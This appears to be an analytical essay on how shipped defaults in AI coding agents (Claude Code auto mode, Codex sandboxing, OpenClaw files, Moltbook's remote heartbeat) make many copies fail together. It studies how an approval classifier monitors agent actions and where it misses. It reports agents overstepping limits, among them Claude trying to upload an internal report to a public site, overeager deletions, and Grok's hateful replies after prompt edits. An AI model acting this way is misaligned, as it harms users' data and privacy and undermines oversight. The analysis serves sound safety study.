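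Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had manually written an allow rule for the Bash tool by June 2026, and that the share was growing by about a percentage point a week. It also reports that 62% had at some time either used bypass mode, which skips nearly all prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" on a Bash command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

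The three numbers measure different things. The 62% groups people who run everything unchecked with people who once told the agent to stop asking about a test command, and it includes anyone who ever did either, even if they later reversed it. The 25% counts sessions, so a small number of heavy users could account for much of it. Neither figure covers scripted runs, which Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes as a substantial share of Claude Code's activity. Nobody is there to answer prompts during those runs, so whoever writes the script presumably has to set the permissions beforehand.

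Anthropic published the June figures in an announcement that replaced the old default. It argued that approving each action no longer protected people as intended and that an automated check did better, so evidence that users were already avoiding the prompts helped its argument. That is a reason for caution about which measures it chose and how it combined them, but less of a reason to doubt that users were avoiding the prompts. The February study, which appeared six months earlier and wasn't promoting a new default, also found many people turning approvals off. However, both use Anthropic's own logs and cover one product used mostly by programmers.

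### Settings that interrupt and settings that don't

Administrators left most parameters of their storage systems alone, yet about half of Claude Code's active terminal users rewrote a permission rule. The most likely explanation is that the permission prompts kept interrupting their work. Anthropic reports that developers face dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day, often in the middle of other work, and approve 97% of them. Someone who approves nearly every prompt is interrupted often and sees very little benefit.

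Other settings are silent, meaning that a deployer doesn't run into them during ordinary work. In Claude Code, the release channel and the built-in instructions for commits are examples. Someone who never reads the documentation might use the product for a year without learning that either can be changed. The data suggest that people change the settings that interrupt them and keep the silent ones, so the premise would hold for much of an agent's configuration but not for its approval prompts.

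The evidence for this is indirect. The closest thing to a test is Xu and colleagues' comparison of visible and internal parameters within the same products, but a visible effect is not the same as an interruption. Anthropic gives figures only for permissions, so there is no rate for a silent setting among the same users to compare them with. Its figures also can't be fairly compared with the repository counts, because they count users rather than shared projects.

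Another explanation is that whether people keep a default may depend on how easy it is to change, and have little to do with irritation. A developer can answer a permission prompt with "don't ask again" on the spot, but to change a silent setting she must first discover it and then find where to change it. Asking every new deployer about a silent setting once, and letting them change it with one key, would help to tell these explanations apart.

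Context files are by far the most common customisation in repositories, even though no prompt asks for one. They may still largely fit the pattern, because a missing file also interrupts the developer's work. An agent that doesn't know how to build the project will run the wrong command, and the developer will have to correct it in every session until she writes the instruction down. If this explanation is right, the useful question about any default is how often it causes trouble for the person who could change it.

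Deployers constantly notice a cautious default because of its prompts and refusals, but they usually don't notice a permissive one until something goes wrong, and for most copies of an agent nothing does. Over time, they will therefore tend to loosen strict settings and keep loose ones, even if they have no general taste for risk. The mode that now ships with Claude Code should be a good test of whether interruptions drive people away from defaults. Its automated check interrupts people much less often than the old prompts did, so if interruptions are the cause, far fewer people should switch away from this default.

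### Leaving the default for the same place

People who abandon a default may still choose the same alternative. In one small example, most of the Harvard employees who left their Blue Cross plan took the nearest alternative, a cheaper Blue Cross plan that became available in 1985. Within a year, 466 of them had moved to it. No plan outside these two had a net gain or loss of more than 60 people in any year that Samuelson and Zeckhauser examined.

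Claude Code's allow rules show a similar pattern. Of the users in Anthropic's June figures, 5% had a rule that allowed any shell command. Another 43% had what Anthropic calls interpreter rules, such as `Bash(python:*)` or `Bash(node:*)`, which allow any command that begins with the name of a programming language's interpreter. Anthropic regards these rules as practically equivalent to allowing everything, though they look narrow, because a Python program can delete files, send data over the network or start other programs.

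It is unclear whether the 43% is a share of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If it is a share of all active users, the two groups together make up 48% of users, almost everybody who had written a rule. If it is a share of only the rule writers, about 21% of all users had an interpreter rule. The first reading seems more natural, and on either one a very large group had replaced the shipped setting with nearly the same thing.

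Python and Node are everyday programming tools, so many developers would have met the same prompts and seen the same rule as the obvious way to stop them. The vendor also limits their choices by deciding which answers a prompt offers and how broad a rule can be. People copy each other's settings too. Xu and colleagues found that for 47.4% of the storage system's numeric parameters, the customers who had changed the parameter used at most five different values. They attribute this partly to shared templates, though very few customers may have changed some of those parameters.

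An administrator can also make agents' settings uniform in one step. Garner Health, which Anthropic cites as a customer, used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, and no longer relies on allow rules that people maintain by hand. Before the change, its copies of the agent presumably differed from one developer to the next. Afterwards they shared a mode that the company had chosen in place of the shipped default.

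Some changes to the defaults make agents differ, since two teams that each write a context file end up with different instructions. But two agents can have quite different notes about code style and still share a rule that allows any Python command.

Suppose that the misleading installer message reaches 10,000 copies in Manual mode, where 43% have an interpreter rule for Python. If the model deletes the folder with `rm`, the Python rule doesn't match and the prompt still appears. If it writes a short Python script instead, 4,300 copies delete the folder without a prompt, or about 2,100 on the lower reading of Anthropic's figure. The remaining developers see a prompt, which protects them only if they read it. The copies that delete the folder without a prompt have all departed from the shipped permission rules, yet they fail on the same morning for the same reason.

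## Default permission modes and the move to automated approval

Anthropic removed most permission prompts in response to developers avoiding them. In August 2026 it began to change the default in Claude Code to auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions. If Anthropic's tests are right, the new default is considerably safer on average than the old one. But the copies that keep it all rely on the same classifier, so one gap in its judgement could affect all of them.

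### Five ways to handle one action

In a session at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic gives this as an example of what auto mode has prevented. Whether such a report goes out depends on how the harness handles permissions:

1. Asking for each action, as in Manual mode: the report stays private only if the developer reads the prompt and notices the problem.
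2. Allow rules: if a stored rule covers the code-sharing site's command-line tool, the report goes out without a prompt, because the rule takes no account of what the file contains.
3. Sandbox: the operating system limits what a command can reach once it runs. With network access off, the upload fails whatever the command looks like, and the agent has to request an exception.
4. Automated review: in Anthropic's case the classifier blocked the upload, and Claude Code asked the user what to do next.
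5. No checks, as in bypass mode: the report goes out unless the deployer has written a rule against the command.

A deployer can combine a sandbox, which limits permission scope, with any of the other options. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious. Each new capability must be configured, and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

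### What Claude Code and Codex ship with

| Product | How it runs | Shipped arrangement | Who reviews an action that needs approval | Documentation as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Interactively, in a terminal or the VS Code editor | Auto mode | The classifier | 24 November 2026 |
| Claude Code | Interactively, in an organisation with the configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law | Manual mode | The user | 24 November 2026 |
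| Claude Code | In scripted runs | Manual mode | Nobody; the harness denies the action unless a rule or script approves it | 24 November 2026 |
| Codex | On the user's machine | Sandbox, with network access off | The user | May and June 2026 |

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies mainly on its sandbox, which typically covers the current project folder. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a separate approval policy that determines when the agent must stop and ask. It lists three common policies: asking before any command outside a trusted set, asking only when Codex needs to leave the sandbox, and never asking. Requests go to the user unless the deployer turns on Auto-review, which sends them to a second agent. OpenAI separated the two roles because the main agent is optimised to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat approval as an obstacle.

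Under OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the second agent doesn't check routine actions that the sandbox already allows. If a misleading installer message led many copies of Codex to delete a data folder inside the project, the deletion would probably run in all of them without review, whereas Claude Code's auto mode would send it to the classifier. The public upload would fail in every copy of Codex that kept the network setting, with no judgement involved. A sandbox's gaps are just as uniform as a classifier's, but a deployer can work out in advance where they are.

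### From opt-in to default

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in the last week of March 2026, at first only on the Team plan. At the time, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called the existing default "purposefully conservative" and recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. Anthropic's weekly release note *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026) records its arrival on the Pro plan. In June, Anthropic let customers of three cloud providers opt in (Anthropic, 2026).

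On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. By 23 September, it had also relaxed its advice. Its *Choose a permission mode* did not require isolation for hands-off work in auto mode and treated a sandbox or container as an extra layer of defence.

The switch to auto mode applied to people who had never chosen a mode. Those who had saved a different mode kept it but saw a one-time prompt in Claude Code asking whether they wanted to change. Modes pinned by an organisation stayed in place. Anthropic left auto mode opt-in for Enterprise plans, cloud platforms and customers who call its models through the API, to give administrators time to review it. It planned to extend the default to them within about a month, but on 23 September their sessions still started in Manual mode.

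On 22 October, Anthropic announced that, from a week later, most Claude apps would also start in auto mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By 24 November, it listed auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan and provider, from version 2.1.283 of Claude Code onwards. Auto mode went from a preview on one plan to the default for nearly all interactive use in about eight months. The staged rollout gave Anthropic some chance to notice problems early. A few exceptions remain besides those in the table. For example, sessions that use some older models start in Manual mode because those models don't support auto mode.

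Claude Code also steers people who have left the default, auto mode, back towards it. In Manual mode, the prompt for a shell command usually includes an option to approve the command and switch the session to auto mode, whereas people whose first session starts in auto mode see a single notice with a link to the documentation. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's site, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. Interruptions probably drove people away from the old default. However, a project cannot impose the looser modes on its contributors, because Claude Code ignores auto and bypass mode when they are set in a project's own settings files.

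### How the classifier decides

In auto mode, an action goes through these steps:

1. The harness applies the deployer's rules, but it sets aside allow rules broad enough to run any code, including the Python and Node rules that so many users had written.
2. File reads and edits inside the project go ahead, apart from edits to a few protected files. Anthropic's reasoning is that developers can review such edits through version control.
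3. Most other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.
4. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. Whatever it flags goes to a second stage, which reasons about the same material before it decides.

The second stage makes auto mode tolerable to use but somewhat less safe. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of them, and the two together wrongly blocked 0.4%. Anthropic also tested 52 real *overeager actions*, in which the agent went beyond what the user had asked for with no attacker involved. The first stage alone let 6.6% of these through, and the two together let through 17%, or about nine actions. With so small a sample, the true rate for both stages could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet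 4.6 in that test and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, so the rate may have changed.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's actions other than simple lookups, and the contents of CLAUDE.md. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations, which might bias the classifier towards approval, and the results of tool calls, which might contain hostile text. In the installer scenario, the classifier therefore never receives the error message that misled the agent, so the message can't mislead it directly. It receives the request to install a package and the command to delete a data folder that the user never mentioned, and its default rules forbid such deletions.

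A user's approval in conversation normally covers one action. Without that approval, a blocked agent receives the reason for the block and usually tries a safer route. If repeated blocks pause auto mode, the harness prompts the user directly, and auto mode resumes when the user approves the pending action. In a scripted run with no user to prompt, the action stays blocked and the agent continues. By default, a few actions skip the classifier. For instance, a recognised command to delete the home folder brings up a prompt in the terminal, and Claude Code refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes.

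In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review each action, and Claude Code refuses the action if they return no verdict. A fault on those servers could therefore stall unattended agents in many companies at once. That would be a correlated failure, though usually a much less harmful one than losing files.

Most of the classifier's instructions are a fixed template that Anthropic ships to everyone. Deployers can edit what counts as trusted, which actions to block and which exceptions to allow. Sonnet 5 is the default reviewer whichever model runs the agent, so agents running different models often share a reviewer, although recent versions let deployers pick another. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. An experiment that switches the permission mode therefore changes the agent's behaviour as well as how its actions are reviewed.

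### Testers against the classifier

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a prepared environment, not on their own projects, and knew the vendor was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, without running the command. The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic published enough counts to fill in the full table.

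| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier stopped by itself. The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue can't fully explain why the testers approved so many dangerous commands, since they approved about five out of six even when fresh.

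Claude Code users approve nearly every individual permission request but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. Plans come up less often and describe a whole piece of work, which probably makes them easier to judge than single commands. The test shows that people are poor at checking commands one by one, but it doesn't establish that they are poor at supervising agents in general.

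The set-up probably favoured the classifier. The testers had no project at risk, so they may have been more careless than a developer at work. A command planted in an unrelated session is also easy to catch for a classifier that compares actions with the user's request. An overeager action arises from the task and looks much more like something the user might have wanted, which may be why the classifier missed 17% of those in Anthropic's earlier test and 11% here. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the testers' sessions.

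### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model scored each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severity ran from 0 to 10, with 7 meaning damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level.

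But the two groups may have been doing different work. Auto mode was still optional in those months, and some people switch it off for their riskiest tasks. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto, a software company, who switches out of auto mode when a session touches live infrastructure and checks each call by hand. Sessions like his would add serious accidents to the manual group even if manual review protected them better than auto mode would.

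Using only flagged sessions causes another problem, because Anthropic doesn't report how often its pipeline flags sessions in each mode. If it flagged one in 100 manual sessions and one in 30 auto mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would have occurred in about 6 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 8 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, which reverses the result. These flagging rates are invented, and the real ones could just as easily widen the gap. Session length also favours auto mode, since longer sessions contain more actions that could go wrong. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it is much weaker evidence than the experiment with testers.

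### Independent studies of permission decisions

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action. In another, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The last group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

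| How participants controlled the assistant | People | Share of overreach actions blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18 |
| Model allowed some and passed on the rest | 44 | 53.9% | 10 |
| Wrote their own rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The model approved none of the seven overreach actions itself and sent them all to the participants, who approved 46% of them, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. Yan didn't test these two groups against each other, so the small difference may be due to chance. Still, removing eight prompts evidently didn't make people much more careful about the other ten. In Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, a blocked action normally goes back to the agent, so the user often doesn't have to decide.

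The people who wrote rules did worst, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the overreach actions that came back to them. After a correction for multiple comparisons, they still did significantly worse than the group that approved every action, but the difference from the automated group was no longer significant. Yan had also recruited extra people for the rule-writing condition after the random assignment ended, though the original sample gave similar results. As in Anthropic's test, nobody had anything real at stake.

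Yan's figures also show that people respond differently to the same request. Of the 34 people who saw every action, 12 approved permanently deleting an old work timesheet and 22 refused. But 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to. Human reviewers seem to disagree about actions that look risky and to approve harmless-looking ones almost unanimously.

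Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about how they decide on permission requests. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

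These self-reports come from people recruited through professional contacts and online communities, and they probably overstate how careful the respondents are. About 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the 97% of prompts that Claude Code users approve. The study is more useful on what changes people's behaviour. Respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6%) and at unexpected requests (63.6%), and interviewees described paying less attention under deadlines or inside a sandbox. Two developers may therefore treat the same dangerous prompt quite differently, though both will probably approve it if it looks like the many before it.

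### One reviewer in every copy

A gap in the classifier can affect every copy of the agent that meets the same situation, whereas a developer's mistaken approval of a command usually affects only one. Suppose that over several years 100 different misleading messages each reach 10,000 copies, and every copy proposes a dangerous command in response. The table uses the rates from Anthropic's test. In the last column, r is the correlation between copies' failures, assuming such messages are rare and nothing else goes wrong.

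| Reviewer | Messages that cause damage | Copies damaged each time | Total damaged | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | about 8,640 | 864,000 | 0.86 |
| Classifier, if its misses are random | 100 | about 1,100 | 110,000 | 0.11 |
| Classifier, if it misses the same commands in every copy | 11 | 10,000 | 110,000 | 1 |

The classifier reduces the total by about 87% in both cases. If it misses the same commands everywhere, the worst event grows from 8,640 copies to 10,000. The increase is small because people as inattentive as these testers already fail almost together. Judged by r alone, the classifier would look worse here, even though it does about an eighth as much damage.

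The choice between human reviewers and a classifier is harder when the reviewers are more careful. Yan's participants who saw every action approved 40% of the overreaching ones. At that rate, each message would damage about 4,000 copies. A classifier miss that hit the whole fleet would damage two and a half times as many, but it would happen much less often. A company whose staff actually check every command might reasonably prefer its own reviewers.

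Anthropic hasn't published enough to show whether the classifier misses commands at random or keeps missing the same ones. It doesn't report how many distinct commands the testers saw or how often the classifier blocked each one. If Anthropic had used 18 commands equally often and the classifier had always missed two of them, there would have been about 117 misses, close to the 116 that occurred. But there would also have been 116 misses if Anthropic had used 1,053 different commands once each and the classifier had missed 116 of them.

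The published counts suggest that the classifier's misses are at least partly systematic. If the misses were pure chance, they should be equally common whether testers approved or rejected the command. But the classifier allowed 12% of the commands that testers approved (110 of 910) and only 4% of those they rejected (6 of 143). A simple significance test puts the probability of a gap this large arising by chance below 1%. Some commands were evidently harder for both the testers and the classifier to catch, most likely because they look less dangerous.

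Anthropic's engineering account also suggests that the classifier's mistakes may repeat. In most of the misses its staff examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as the user's consent. Thousands of users give agents similarly vague instructions, so this kind of mistake could easily recur. However, the first stage's 6.6% miss rate doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions out of 52, so Anthropic presumably averaged several runs. If so, the first stage didn't always give the same answer for the same action.

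Copies are also less alike than the table implies, because users phrase their requests differently and some deployers add their own protections. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, use deny rules to block the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes. Those rules would still block such a command if the classifier missed it. Garner Health's platform engineering manager configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

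A shared reviewer is also easier to fix. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, worked with Anthropic and tested its classifier with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic then improved the classifier. On a separate test set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. No vendor could make every developer more attentive that quickly. But the new version also missed about 2% of the attacks the old one had caught, and an update of this kind would give every copy the new mistakes along with the corrections.

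Anthropic could answer the question by running each dangerous command through the classifier in many different sessions and publishing each command's block rate. If most rates were close to 0% or 100%, the copies would tend to fail together. If most were around 89%, the failures would be scattered across the fleet.

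## Default system prompts, tools and schedules

A permission check acts only on what the model proposes, and the vendor also influences those proposals through the system prompt. Changing one line of that prompt changes the input to every session without changing the model's weights. People who call the same model through an API with their own instructions don't receive that line.

How quickly a prompt change takes effect depends on where the vendor keeps the prompt. When xAI edits the prompt of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, the edit can apply from the next reply. Anthropic changes Claude Code's prompt in new releases, so a copy picks up the edit when it updates and restarts. Deployers don't have to do anything in either case. An edit that goes wrong is a natural experiment, because the same model behaves differently before and after it.

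### Two edits to Grok

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt of Grok's reply bot without authorisation. Newsday (2025) attributes the change to an xAI employee. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that the edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it bypassed the company's code review. xAI's account confirms that the edit caused Grok's off-topic replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. The company did not release the wording of the edit, so it is unclear how strongly worded the instruction had to be to produce those replies.

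xAI explained the second incident in more detail, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the bot brought back a set of instructions that xAI had retired. Grok began to post antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and xAI took it offline after 16 hours. Its engineers then ran ablations, in which they changed parts of the prompt to see which ones mattered, and blamed three lines. One encouraged Grok not to worry about offending "politically correct" people. Another had it reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The last asked for engaging, human-sounding replies.

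All three lines are about how Grok should reply, yet xAI said that they led it to set aside its core values in some circumstances and to reinforce whatever a user had already posted in the thread, including hate speech. Much of the damage therefore depended on the thread, since the same lines were probably harmless under a post about gardening but very harmful under an extremist one. However, Engadget reports that Grok made some of the Nazi references without any prompting.

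The prompt may not fully explain the failure. On 12 July Elon Musk, who founded xAI, wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in from the foundation model (quoted in Maginative, 2025). If he was right, the failure required both an instruction to match the surroundings and a model that would follow it even when the surroundings were extremist. xAI's statement doesn't mention testing the same lines on another model, which could have separated the prompt's effect from the model's.

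### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

| What Anthropic changed | Dates | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort, from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Handling of old reasoning in sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
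| A length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

None of these changes altered the model's weights, and Anthropic says its API was unaffected. The behaviour of Opus 4.6 changed for developers who used it through Claude Code, but not for those who used it directly.

The length limit is the clearest case of a prompt edit. Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, so Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. Weeks of internal testing found no problems. After complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop in quality for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The instruction, written with one model in mind, had also applied to two others and made at least one of them slightly worse at coding. A 3% drop is too small for any single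 user to notice, but it affected a very large number of sessions.

The reasoning-effort change is evidence about whether people keep defaults. Effort determines how long the model thinks before it acts, and users can change it with a single command, `/effort`. When people complained, Anthropic added notices at startup and a selector on the screen, but most users stayed on medium. Some of them may have liked the faster replies, and Anthropic doesn't say how large "most" was. The difficulty of changing the setting is a poor explanation, since the change was easy and Anthropic had advertised the option. The episode fits better with the idea that people change settings that interrupt them, because medium effort gave worse answers but never stopped anyone in the middle of a task.

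The idle-session fault was a bug in the harness, and no deployer could have switched it off. Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an hour idle. Instead, it cleared reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users triggered the bug at different times, depending on when they returned to an idle session. Each of the three changes also affected a different part of Claude Code's traffic on a different schedule, so their combined effect looked like a broad, uneven decline. At first, Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in user feedback. Although the failures had common causes, they never produced a spike as obvious as Grok's.

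On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and it later rolled the update back. The problem came from the model itself. Ezell and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial separately, may have tipped the balance in combination. OpenAI had no faulty line in a prompt to delete, and the reliable remedy was to restore the earlier version. Whether the prompt or the model changes, users see many conversations start to go wrong in the same way on a certain day, so the date of a failure doesn't show which one caused it. A better clue is whether the same model misbehaves outside the product.

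### What OpenClaw ships

People who own OpenClaw agents choose which model to run, so the same default text can reach agents running on quite different models. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (Wieczorek, 2026) describes the files that contain this text. The owner and the agent fill in some of them during their first conversation, when they settle the agent's name, tone, avatar and emoji and record what to call the owner. SOUL.md, which sets out the agent's principles, comes already written.

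Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) print the default version from April 2026 in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*. It opens by telling the agent that it is not a chatbot but is "becoming someone". It then instructs the agent to help without filler phrases, have opinions, and try to work things out before asking. The agent is also told to be careful with external actions, such as emails and public posts, to be bold with internal ones, such as reading and organising files, and to keep private things private.

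The default AGENTS.md has more practical rules. The agent must not run destructive commands without asking, and should prefer the recoverable trash folder to permanent deletion. It must also ask before it sends an email, posts in public or does anything else that "leaves the machine". An agent that obeyed these rules would do little harm in the installer scenario, since it would either ask about the data folder or move it to the trash, where the owner could recover it.

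But the same file also lets the agent commit and push its own changes without asking, and pushing usually sends code off the machine to a remote server. Every agent that uses the default file has this contradiction in its instructions, and its model has to resolve it each time. Copies of one model would probably tend to resolve it the same way, though different models might not. OpenClaw's developers also encourage the agent to record lessons in AGENTS.md, so some copies may eventually write down a resolution there.

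OpenClaw agents also get some of their tools as text, in instruction files called skills, which owners can download from a marketplace called ClawHub. Two agents with the same skill have the same commands and web addresses to call. A skill can also contain instructions about when to act.

### One remote file on a timer

Moltbook shows how much a skill and a schedule can do together. It is a forum, modelled on Reddit, where AI agents post and comment while people watch. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, explain how an OpenClaw agent takes part:

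1. The owner has the agent install the Moltbook skill.
2. Following the skill's instructions, the agent adds an entry to its HEARTBEAT.md checklist.
3. OpenClaw's half-hourly timer starts a turn, and the agent reaches the entry.
4. If 30 minutes have passed since the last visit, the agent downloads a file called heartbeat.md from Moltbook's server and carries out the steps in it.

The owner makes one decision, at step 1. After that, Moltbook's operators decide what the agent does on each visit, and they can rewrite the file at any time without the owner seeing the new version. The timer that the Moltbook entry relies on is a default, but the entry itself is not, because the owner chose to install the skill.

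The timer also means that many copies can meet the same trigger before anyone intervenes. If 10,000 agents each check the file every 30 minutes, starting at random moments, about 333 read it in any given minute and all of them read it within half an hour. A bad instruction would reach the average agent after 15 minutes. If the operators took 16 hours to respond, as xAI did in July 2025, each agent would read the instruction about 32 times. At Moltbook's original interval of four hours, each would read it about four times. A correction would spread just as fast, but it wouldn't undo anything the agents had already done.

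Copies of Claude Code running in a terminal are less exposed, because they encounter a bad package or a misleading error message only when their users happen to be working.

Jobs scheduled for exact times could synchronise agents even more tightly. The default AGENTS.md recommends the heartbeat for checks whose timing can drift and a scheduled job for anything that needs an exact time, giving 9 a.m. on Mondays as the example. If many owners or agents copy the example, thousands of jobs could start in the same minute in each time zone. This is speculation, but example values do seem to act as defaults. In every version of the Moltbook files that Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered, the sample code for a new post used the community called "general", and 63.4% of all posts went there.

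Real agents act less regularly than assumed in this calculation. Of the 100 most active accounts still running near the end of Zerhoudi and colleagues' study, 99 acted at irregular intervals, typically in bursts a few minutes or even seconds apart. Those accounts were probably running their own scripts. Of the agents with at least five recorded actions, 92.7% had stopped before the last two days of the 40-day study. The number of agents is also uncertain. Wieczorek gives 2,852,409 agents on Moltbook on 3 March 2026, but only about 121,000 accounts posted anything in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data.

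### Six edits to the Moltbook files

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from late January to early March 2026. They also recovered 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and compared them to find when the operators had made changes. They measured activity before and after each change, over seven days where they had enough data.

| Date (2026) | Change to the files | What happened |
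|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit on comments | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Agents check in every 30 minutes, not every four hours | Median wait for a first comment rose from 36 to 51 seconds |
| 8 February | Caps on what new agents may do in their first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the general community | Cryptocurrency posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
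| 25 February | Puzzle to solve before a post becomes visible; looser advice on following others | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day |
| About 1 March | Redesigned checklist, with a rule against posting just because time has passed | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

Several of these shifts are very large, and they occurred across agents whose owners could choose different models. This is good evidence that one text file can change the behaviour of a whole population of agents within days. The figures for single changes are much less reliable, because there was no comparison group and the operators often changed several things at once, as on 25 February. The drop in March only partly reversed the February surge, since agents were still posting more per day afterwards than in mid-February. Some changes may also have worked through Moltbook's servers, if those refused actions over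 the limit, rather than through anything the agents read. However, the cap of three posts for new agents can't have been enforced very strictly, because they still averaged 3.57 posts on their first day.

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents ignore general advice until it becomes an explicit step in the checklist. Their main example is upvoting, which the skill had long encouraged but made a step only in the March redesign. The share of comments with an upvote then rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, while the share of posts with one fell slightly. That is a weak result for an explicit instruction, at least in the four days of data they had. The wider conclusion may still be right, but the rules about how much to post support it better.

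They also call behaviour instruction-driven if it changed when Moltbook's files changed, as posting volume and spam did, and model-driven if it stayed the same, as the flattering tone and similar vocabulary in every community did. The second label doesn't follow, because OpenClaw's own shipped files also stayed the same, and a shared SOUL.md could have produced a shared tone just as well as shared weights could. Testing this would require varying the persona file and the model separately.

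### Thirteen agents for a week

In spring 2026, Wilson and colleagues at Columbia University ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with a timer that fired every 20 minutes, and recorded about 400 sessions from each. All thirteen had the same HEARTBEAT.md. The control agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash and otherwise default files. Four agents differed from it only in SOUL.md, four ran on other models, and four had extra rules about autonomy and memory in AGENTS.md.

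| What varied | Agents | Average words per post or comment | Communities in which the agent took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 1 | 92 | 8 |
| Persona file | 4 | 9 to 261 | 4 to 9 |
| Model | 4 | 96 to 216 | 1 to 6 |
| Operating rules | 4 | 66 to 93 | 4 to 11 |

Wilson and colleagues call the persona file the dominant influence on behaviour, but the range they found, from 9 to 261 words, mostly reflects the personas they picked. Oracle, which averaged nine words, had instructions that recommended one precise sentence over a paragraph. Explainer, which averaged 261, had instructions that told it to unpack every idea fully. The two less extreme personas averaged 84 and 122 words, a smaller spread than the one between models. Lightly editing SOUL.md would probably change an agent less than switching models.

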